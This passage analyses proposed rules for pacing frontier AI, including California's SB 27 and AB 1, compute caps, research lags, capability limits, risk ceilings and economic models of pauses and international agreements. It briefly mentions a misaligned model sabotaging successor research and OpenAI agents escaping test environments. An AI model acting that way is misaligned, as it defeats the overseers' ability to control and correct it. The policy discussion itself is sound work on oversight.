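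These three would leave stronger state laws in place, but other federal drafts would not. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that nobody has formally introduced, would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

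Override clauses matter because the most detailed pacing bill is a state bill. On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which contains both a compute cap and a research lag. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would put outside evaluators inside AI companies. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, co-sponsors both bills, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans.

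The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). SB 27's cap and lag would begin on 1 April 2027. California statutes normally take effect the January after they pass, so an April start would require lawmakers to pass the bill as an urgency measure, by a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill would also need a new governor's signature, since Gavin Newsom leaves office in January.

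### Testing before release, with power to block

A testing rule requires a developer to give its model to testers before release, and lets the government block the release if the results are bad enough. Amodei proposed one version in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, using the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft as a guide. A government agency, or private testers authorised by one, would examine every model above a compute threshold. They would look for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on those grounds.

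The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released, so the developer would have to wait if officials were slow or short of staff. If the government instead had only the power to block a release, the model would come out unless officials acted in time. This would burden users less, but it depends on an agency that can reach a decision within weeks.

A rule that applies only to release does not restrict internal use. Amodei's November outline would also apply before release. As Lifland (2026) quotes it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and the government could block those steps as well as commercial release. Of the changes between Amodei's two proposals, this one matters most for capability.

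To test a model properly, inspectors need to run it with its safeguards off and use a lot of computation. Some hacking abilities appear only when the model can use many tokens, so a tester who allows too few could pass a dangerous model. To judge internal use, inspectors would also need to see the company's security, monitoring and plans for the model.

A developer could comply with a release rule by keeping its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and selling a weaker one. It could also split a large advance into several updates and argue that none is a new model. A rule that counted only new pretraining runs would have missed o1, o3 and GPT-5. Release delays hurt users most, including the security teams that want a new model to find flaws before attackers do.

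Lifland supports the power to block models but expects contested judgement calls even with the well-defined process that Amodei wants, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. Companies would find it especially hard to predict what would get a model blocked under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding standards.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could lead a company to hold back a risky model without being ordered to. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If frontier models kept improving at their recent pace, they would gain 21 to 28 ECI points in that time, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

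### Limits on research compute

A developer divides its chips among serving customers, safety work, and the training and experiments that lead to better models. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which at least 70% must serve customers and at least 25% must go to safety, leaving at most 5% for improving capability. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and about $2 billion on running models for users. Under the example limits, a company with that balance could use only about a fourteenth of its research and training compute for capability work.

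Auditors would find it hard to separate safety research from capability research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for both. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish all the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so a company that hid capability research there would be giving it to its rivals. The government would track capability with an index such as the ECI, preferably with some private benchmarks, and adjust the percentages accordingly.

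SB 27 would set a single maximum share of computing power for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The percentage is still blank. The cap would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past year, counting chips and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but much of their analysis lists the bill's weaknesses. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

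California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the lag every quarter. From July 2027, it could impose other limits on the pace of progress or require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, any such step would require formal findings and a review of less burdensome options. Quarterly reviews are frequent for a regulator, but a developer can release a new flagship model between two of them.

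A percentage cap is also a loose limit on a growing company. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips for capability research and a new cap lowers that to 30%. If the developer doubles its chips within a year, it will have as many research chips as it started with, though only half as many as it would have had without the cap. However, it would have to find enough other work for the remaining 70%. Under the 70/25/5 split, every additional chip for capability research requires 14 more for customers and 5 more for safety.

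Inspectors would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, and a consistent way to add up the computing those jobs used. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. For example, a company might have 40 chips on research running at 40% of their maximum speed and 60 chips serving customers at 10%. Research takes 73% of the total if the company counts the operations the chips actually performed, but only 40% if it counts by their maximum speed, so a developer that could choose would report 40%.

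Lifland and colleagues describe other ways around the cap. Independent startups could do AI research with a large developer's models without the work counting towards that developer's limit, and the results might then reach the developer. A developer might also avoid the cap by doing its research with models trained on less than 10^25 FLOP. Even an honest company would keep improving through better algorithms and data, though more slowly.

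Users would probably benefit at first, because companies would have more capacity to sell and would need customers for it. Some would use it to let models work longer on each problem. Users would be worse off later, when the next model arrived late or improved less.

Leicht says input limits are the most popular kind of pacing because they are easy to measure and agree on. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving users, and David Sacks has made a similar case for spending on products instead of recursive self-improvement. But Leicht thinks companies could game the limits fairly easily. According to Mowshowitz, Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, worries about caps on a share of compute but likes other parts of SB 27.

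### Research lags

A research lag restricts which models a developer's own researchers can use, without restricting customers. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Researchers would work with older models, and the permitted level of capability would rise as newer models passed the nine-month mark. The wait would also give people time to examine a model before it helps train its successor, since a misaligned model could sabotage that research or pass on its goals.

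Amodei's outline suggests a much shorter wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He presents it as a speed limit that would prevent "full RSI", his term for models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Lifland calls 60 to 90 days a good first step but would lengthen the wait.

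The two American proposals define a new model differently. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could give its researchers a series of small improvements and argue that none was significant. SB 27 prevents this by counting the waiting period from the last change to the model's weights. Each further change would restart the waiting period, so a developer would probably freeze one copy for future research use and keep training another.

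SB 27 also leaves the length of its lag blank. During the lag, a developer could train the new model further, evaluate it, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's outputs to materially improve its architectures or training processes. Customers could therefore use a model for AI research before its developer could, which reverses the usual order.

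The largest loophole is again the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues argue that a new model below this threshold may already be better than an older, larger one that has waited out the delay. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.5 support this. Epoch estimates that the model was below the threshold, yet in January 2026 it scored about 2 ECI points above the frontier trend line's value nine months earlier. Under a nine-month lag with this exemption, a developer would have done better to train a small new model than to use the best large one allowed. Some of Kimi K2.5's efficiency may come from copying stronger models, but a frontier company can copy its own. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

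Enforcement would be more intrusive than for a compute cap. An inspector would need logs of how staff use each internal model and a way to tell AI research from other uses. The same software may serve customers, safety tests and the next training run. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27's definition is good but perhaps too vague to enforce. Allowing companies to run new models for safety work makes enforcement harder, because SB 27's lag has no equivalent of the rule that companies publish their safety research.

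This rule would have almost no direct downside for users. They might get new models sooner, because a company that cannot use a model for its own research has less reason to keep it private.

In August, Lifland and colleagues recommended choosing either a cap or a lag, but they now favour combining them. They expect a cap to slow progress immediately. They expect a lag to matter more once models do most of the research, when each generation would otherwise follow the last very quickly.

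### Capability limits that rise as safeguards improve

A capability limit restricts progress directly, whereas a compute cap or a lag restricts something that contributes to it. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. In Leicht's terms, the proposal combines a speed limit with a safety gate at each capability limit.

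Such a rule needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text, and comes directly from the loss that developers track during pretraining:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Lower is better. The refitted formula for Hoffmann's scaling law gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.9739, which corresponds to a perplexity of 7.20. Ten times the training compute would reduce perplexity to 6.83, and another tenfold increase would reduce it to 6.59. Under the formula, it could never fall below 6.15.

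To take invented numbers, a rule might forbid any developer from training a model to a loss below 6.8 on a secret collection of texts until the developer had shown that it could protect the weights and monitor the model's actions. The limit would then drop to 6.7. Developers can forecast loss before a large run starts, so they would know in advance whether they would hit the limit, and an inspector could check the model at intervals during training. Unlike a release test, the rule could therefore prevent a model from being created.

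Perplexity also does not saturate within months, as benchmarks now do, and it carries some information about abilities, given the loss thresholds described earlier. But it gives no natural meaning to "exceeding human ability". *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even a small version of GPT-3 already predicted tokens better than people did. Someone would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead over people at, say, hacking or AI research.

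On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The o1 model shows why Kaplan's first and last points are serious. Because o1 shares a base model with GPT-4o, a limit on the base model's perplexity would not have delayed any of the jump. If pretraining counts towards the limit and reinforcement learning does not, companies have an obvious reason to do more reinforcement learning. The limit also would not cover gains from longer answers and better tools.

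A developer could also game the number without much difficulty. It could make all of its model's predictions slightly less confident, which raises perplexity without changing which answer the model ranks first. It could also train the model without the kinds of text that the test uses. Perplexity per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so a fair test would have to measure it per character. Small errors would matter a great deal, because at the levels in the example a difference of 0.1 corresponds to more than twice the training compute.

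A broader index would capture the effects of reinforcement learning but would be less precise. The uncertainty in one model's ECI score can equal four to six months of frontier progress, so a limit based on ECI could stop a model months too early or too late. Kaplan is right that perplexity is not enough for such a rule on its own, but it could be one of several measurements and provide an early warning before a large training run.

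Other proposals also include capability limits. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and SB 27 could allow absolute limits as well as limits on speed, according to Mowshowitz. Amodei's outline would block the training or use of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland disagrees with this approach and prefers compute caps for now. A compute cap restrains a company even if people can't agree on how capable its models are or whether its safeguards are good enough.

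Users would wait for any model above the limit, but they could still get cheaper and faster versions of what was already allowed. A voluntary agreement between companies to observe such limits would also raise the antitrust problems described earlier.

### A ceiling on risk

Governments want to limit the chance of a disaster, and compute, model age and perplexity are all proxies for it. In the AI Futures Project's last option, independent assessors would estimate that chance directly. A company would have to keep it below a ceiling, and Lifland and colleagues give 1% a month as an example. Developers would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

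The rule could apply at any stage. If the main danger were theft of the model's weights, a company might have to improve its security before training began. If the danger came from automated research, it might have to limit internal use. A company could move quickly if it had good safeguards but would otherwise have to stop. Lifland and colleagues expect the rule to encourage developers to agree on AI algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, since adopting them would reduce everyone's assessed risk.

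The 1% figure is only an example, but the choice of number matters a great deal. A company at exactly 1% a month would run an 11% risk over a year. If five companies did so, and their risks were independent, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 45%. To keep the total near 1% a year, each company's ceiling would have to be about 0.017% a month. No assessor can tell a risk of 0.017% from one of 0.1% for an event that has never happened.

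Assessors would need to see almost everything, including the models, the training methods, the security systems, internal use, and the company's plans. A developer could keep advancing by making its systems safer, which is the goal, or by finding more sympathetic assessors. Banks that issued mortgage securities had a similar choice before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid the agencies that rated those securities. Licensing the assessors and having the government assign them to companies would both help.

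It would be hard to predict which models users might lose, because that would depend on each assessment of whether a developer could show its model to be safe. Lifland and colleagues call a well-run version ideal but admit that it would take longer to prepare. It would also be more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government, because officials could disguise a political decision as a subjective estimate.

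### Embedded evaluators

Most of these rules would depend on information that only the developer has. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. In Amodei's outline, they would judge whether safety practices are adequate and check that they work as the company describes. They could use chip records to check compliance with a compute cap, usage logs to check a lag, and test results to check a capability limit. An auditor who arrives shortly before release would see much less of this information.

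Amodei writes that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. California's AB 1 would require frontier developers to have them. The bill would set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk under the state's existing AI safety law. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the bill's evaluators as independent. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators.

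Giving evaluators access does not by itself delay a jump. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's monitoring of Anthropic and the supervision of banks. Bank supervisors can change what a bank does because the government can impose serious penalties, while a nonprofit invited in by a company has no such power. This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, but it applies less to AB 1, which Mowshowitz expects to add real enforcement.

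SB 27 combines a strict rule with weak checks. Very large developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, their compute allocation, and staff surveys that include how much AI speeds up employees' work. But independent verification would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no auditing power of its own in the meantime, according to Lifland and colleagues. Becker has said the cost of the independent evaluation is still undecided.

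The penalties, which only the attorney general could enforce, are unfinished too. The maximum fine would be the greater of $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue that is still blank. At $1 million a day, a single 90-day violation would cost $90 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter by Epoch AI's estimate. A court could also order the company to stop, which might matter more than the fine if the court acted quickly.

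Evaluators would also have to keep up with the work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, whereas SB 27 calls for a report every month. Leicht doubts that even embedded evaluators could tell whether development was going safely once models were rapidly building their successors. That is a reason to embed evaluators early, while people still do enough of the research to explain it.

### The politics of choosing a rule

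Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone who opposes detailed safety standards might still support slower progress, because it gives security teams and other institutions time to adapt. Slower progress might even protect the industry, since a government that loses control of events is more likely to take over AI development or decide who may use AI. This helps explain why some people who dislike regulation are drawn to input limits, which, unlike safety gates, don't require officials to judge a company's product.

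The same reasoning suggests the first rule may be crude. Leicht expects that after an alarming incident or a sudden acceleration, politicians will ask for a clever way to slow AI. If nobody has one ready, they may shut down one or two companies, ban new releases, or order companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The last of these is the AI Futures Project's own stopgap.

A workable law is still some way off. SB 27 is the only one of these bills with a detailed cap and lag, and lawmakers haven't filled in its two most important numbers. The federal proposals focus on testing and the power to block, and these measures can delay the next generation only if they cover training and internal use.

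| Rule | Stage it delays | What inspectors must see | How a company could still advance | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with power to block | Release; also training and internal use in Amodei's outline | The model without safeguards, and internal plans if the rule covers earlier stages | Use the model privately, or split an advance into small updates | Later access to new models |
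| Cap on research compute | Training and experiments | Which jobs ran on which chips | Buy more chips, improve methods, choose a favourable way of counting, or use exempt models | More capacity at first, better models later |
| Research lag | Internal use for AI research | How staff use each model | Research with older or exempt models, or benefit from outsiders' research | Almost none directly |
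| Rising capability limit | Training, if measured during the run | Capability scores on secret tests | Improve whatever the tests miss | No access to models above the limit |
| Risk ceiling | Any stage | Nearly everything inside the company | Improve safeguards, or find lenient assessors | Varies with each assessment |

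## Economic models of pauses, lags and risk limits

Nobody has yet enforced a compute cap, a research lag or a risk ceiling on an AI company, so estimates of their effects come from economic models. Two papers from November 2026 by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cover most of the rules just described. One models a single company, and the other adds a rival country. Their main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's own assumptions, so the results are implications of those inputs, not forecasts.

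### Three uses for a company's chips

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models future AI development from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering to the point when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which takes 18 months at full speed.

The company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 45% of it serves customers, 50% goes to capability research and 5% goes to safety research. Capability grows according to

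pace of progress = *φ* × √(compute used for capability research)

where *φ* is how productive research is with the current model. It rises tenfold over the period, because better models help more with research. The square root means that four times as much compute only doubles the pace. Compute and *φ* grow together, so research becomes 28 times as fast by the end, and the second half of the capability range takes only about three months.

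Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that makes every later model less dangerous:

monthly growth of *S* = *σ* × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 5%))

Here *s* is the share of compute in safety research and *σ* is the productivity of that research. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated chips, since staff learn something from the models they already run. The other half has diminishing returns. Moving every chip to safety research multiplies its share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

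### State hazard and step hazard

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The danger comes from two sources, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in 2014. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. The total is

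monthly hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the current model's state hazard and *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A total of 1.39, for example, means a probability of 75%.

In this equation, slower development doesn't necessarily reduce risk. A company that takes twice as long to reach the same capability passes through the same steps, so its total step hazard is unchanged, but it spends twice as long with each dangerous model. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. Delay therefore helps mainly by giving safety research time to raise *S*.

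How much a pause helps depends on *σ*, the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan infers this number, the most important in the model, from two guesses by the AI Futures Project: a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and about 40% if the government capped each company's risk. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for that pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the guesses and this assumption are right, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

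### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that slows its own companies may want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no capability will be delayed beyond a set limit. Gan sets the maximum delay at 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Development can then take up to 30 months instead of 18.

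The scenario's hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. If the company puts every chip into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months.

That fits into 30 months only if *σ* is at least 0.57 of its inferred value. If safety research is half as productive as inferred, the minimum becomes 34.4 months, and no schedule can satisfy both promises. A government that can't rule out a value below 0.57 of the inferred one has to give up or loosen one of the promises, or find a way to make the final model less dangerous.

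The ceiling also gives little protection by itself. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. To be much safer, it would have to stay well below the ceiling for most of that period.

### Repeating the same path a year late

The 17.2 months are only a minimum, because a company that uses every chip for safety research makes no progress on capability. Gan therefore looks for a schedule that advances both safety and capability, and finds one that makes use of growing compute.

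For the first 12 months, the company uses all its chips for safety research. By then it has four times as many chips. At full speed, it would have started with half of its original chips on capability research, which is now one eighth of its total. It can therefore follow the original 18-month path exactly, one year late, using one eighth of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety research throughout.

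Both promises hold under this schedule if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan inferred. At the inferred productivity, the schedule would leave a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the minimum productivity, the schedule would leave an 8% chance.

Customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of five years of services because that value grows so quickly that most of it comes in the last two years. A company could not easily survive 30 months without customers, let alone keep doubling its compute every six months, as it does in the model. A government would have to pay for the chips, or the company would have to keep serving some customers and accept more risk.

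### The compute overhang

Growing compute can also undo much of the delay from a pause. If a company accumulates chips while it stops capability research, it restarts with more chips and progresses faster than it would have without the pause. Critics of pauses call this built-up potential for faster progress an overhang.

In Gan's equations, suppose a company stops for 12 months at the start of the period and then returns to its normal 50% research share. It at first moves twice as fast as it would have without the pause, and is still 35% faster at the end. It reaches the final capability 11 months after restarting instead of 18, so the year-long pause delays that capability by only 5.2 months.

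| Length of pause | Final delay if the pause begins at month 0 | Final delay if it begins at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 9.3 months |

A later pause leads to a longer final delay because the company has less time to catch up. These figures assume that companies keep buying chips at the same rate during the pause. If a pause discouraged investment, the overhang would be smaller. But the model leaves out algorithmic improvements that outsiders might make during the pause, which would make the overhang larger.

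*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Progress might be explosive once the pause ended, and people would not have had the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware and nobody could control them.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. Waiting with the weak initial AI model is fairly safe, and the company's later rush shortens the time it spends with much more dangerous ones. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company then waits with an AI model that is already dangerous.

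This result assumes that a step is equally dangerous whether the company takes it in a week or a year. People who worry about an overhang think faster steps are more dangerous, and they have a good case, because a company that moves quickly has less time to notice a problem with one model before using it to build the next. Gan acknowledges that if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, the rush after a pause could add risk.

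A rule can prevent the overhang by limiting research compute after the pause as well. A company finishes 5.2 months late if it restarts with half of its chips, and 12 months late if it restarts with an eighth.

### How the proposed rules compare

Gan also calculates how much each rule would change the chance of catastrophe, starting from 75%. Each rule's strictness is set to delay development by up to a year. The ten versions in the table vary how productive safety research is, how well old knowledge protects new models, and whether danger continues after the period ends.

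| Rule | Change in the main scenario | Range across ten versions | Change if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division of compute | −59 points | −71 to −15 | +5 |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | −55 | −68 to −21 | −5 |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | −12 | −17 to −6 | −4 |
| Risk ceiling | −11 | −74 to +24 | Development never finishes |
| Research lag | −7 | −36 to +12 | +17 |

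The first two rules do best because they move a lot of compute into safety research early. The lag does poorly partly because Gan's version leaves the safety share at 5%. The equations also leave out the benefit of extra time to examine each new model. The table therefore supports adding safety research to any delay more strongly than it supports rejecting lags.

A ceiling on monthly risk delays capability for longer when safety research is less productive, whereas a fixed division of compute causes the same delay however well the research works, and only the risk varies. At half the inferred productivity, the ceiling causes a delay of 25 months, and at a quarter it causes 52. The ceiling can even increase the total risk, because a lower monthly hazard that lasts for years may add up to more than a high one that ends soon.

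That last result depends on Gan's assumption that full speed always carries a 75% risk. If weaker safety research instead makes full speed more dangerous, the full-speed risk at half productivity is 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88%. The long delay appears under both assumptions.

### When to pause

A pause is worth extending by a month if the knowledge gained removes more future hazard than the waiting adds. Gan writes the net saving as

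saving per month = *m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of standing still. At the start of the period, *A* is large and *w* is tiny. Towards the end, little hazard remains to prevent and the current model is dangerous to keep, so pausing starts to increase risk at around month 16.

In the main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause with extra safety research is at the very beginning, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best start moves to month 9, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points more than pausing immediately.

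Bostrom favours a much later pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the most advanced system exists, when researchers can study that system and use it to help them. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it.

The two models differ mainly in whether a finished system is dangerous while its developer waits. In Bostrom's basic model, the AI risk comes all at once when someone launches the system. In Gan's, the risk grows every month the company has it. If a developer could study its most capable model in a secure environment, Bostrom's later pause would be attractive. OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped from their test environments in 2026, which is a reason to prefer an earlier pause.

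Bostrom's results depend just as heavily on how productive safety research is. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best waiting time for different starting risks in the simplest version of the model.

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Best wait at 20% initial risk | Best wait at 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
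| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting gains nothing if safety work makes no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. High risks are acceptable in the model because it counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that a successful launch would raise their life expectancy to 1,400 years, so each year of waiting means many deaths that a successful launch could have prevented. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept less risk. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. An earlier timing model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity.

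### Limits that change with the evidence

In all these calculations, the government follows a fixed plan, although it would learn more as development went on. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study which kind of rule works best when a company knows more than its regulator and is more willing to take risks. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may be irreversible, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits.

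The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were in charge, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. It revises the limit as evidence arrives and charges no taxes or fees below it.

If the company goes right up to the adaptive limit, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, even though it is more eager than the regulator, it must have private information that makes caution worthwhile, and society does at least as well as under the regulator's own plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is also the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

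The proof supports limits that officials review often, such as quarterly, as in California's SB 27. It doesn't establish what pace is safe, and it assumes that the regulator can observe how far the company has scaled its technology. It also covers only one company, so it can't show how a government should respond to a rival abroad.

### A rival six months behind

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a follower country that starts six months behind the leader, close to the average gap between American and Chinese models. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

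follower's pace = own research + 10.6% of the capability gap per month

Diffusion is strong while the gap is wide but weakens as the follower catches up, because less remains to copy. A leader that stops completely therefore stays ahead for 12 months, twice its original lead. If the follower instead matched the leader's speed through its own research alone, it would catch up in about six months.

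The 12-month figure is an input, again from the AI Futures Project, and Gan uses it to infer that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. A simpler version of the calculation would put that share at 94% if the true lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. The model shows how much a follower would have to rely on copying for a year-long pause to be safe, but not whether China relies on it that much.

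The leading country can pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27%. But a mutual pause can last longer, which lowers the risk to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months.

These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI somehow ends the danger from the other's, perhaps by using its own AI as a defense. If each country's development instead stays dangerous until it is complete, the risk is 94% after the one-sided pause and 79% after the 24-month mutual pause. This assumption affects the risk more than who joins the pause does, and there is no evidence to show whether it is correct.

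Some domestic rules increase global risk when a rival keeps racing. A risk ceiling reduces the danger from the leader's own models but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and a research lag raises it to 87%. Both slow the leader most towards the end, which gives the follower time to catch up when models are most dangerous. Fixing the shares of compute at 5% for capability research and 25% for safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41%.

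### Why an agreement gets harder to check

Gan models a mutual pause in which each country might secretly restart. Each country gets a value of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats successfully while the other waits, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both race.

A country gains by cheating unless the chance of getting caught is high enough. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when *q* is about 32%. Fairly modest inspections are enough to remove the incentive, although a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection about two times in three.

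The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to detect a cheating follower before it overtakes the paused leader. Both countries continue to accumulate chips, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The visible gap in capability stays the same throughout the pause, but the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years.

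If the time available for detection halves, inspections must be twice as intensive to keep the chance of detection at 32%. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and will spend no more than that on inspections. The cost of inspections reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

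| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never possible |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

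The exact month means little, because Gan chose the values and the cost of inspections for illustration. If the game uses the catastrophe risks from the main scenario instead of milder ones, an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

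The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader wins the race. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader but still loses, because it has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. If only finishing first mattered, such a follower would have little reason to cheat. The model is more worrying for two countries of nearly equal strength, since either could take the lead at once by secretly restarting.

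### Changing the inputs

The 75% risk is much higher than most estimates. According to Gan, the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. With a full-speed risk of 5%, the minimum productivity for keeping both promises is still 0.57 of the inferred value, partly because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0018. A government that kept the original ceiling would find it far easier to meet.

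Doubling the full-speed period to 36 months lowers the minimum productivity slightly, to 0.50, and barely changes when an agreement fails, from month 18.9 to month 19.1. It affects customers much more, because under the schedule that begins with a year of safety research they now get nothing for four years and lose 43% of five-year services instead of 13%.

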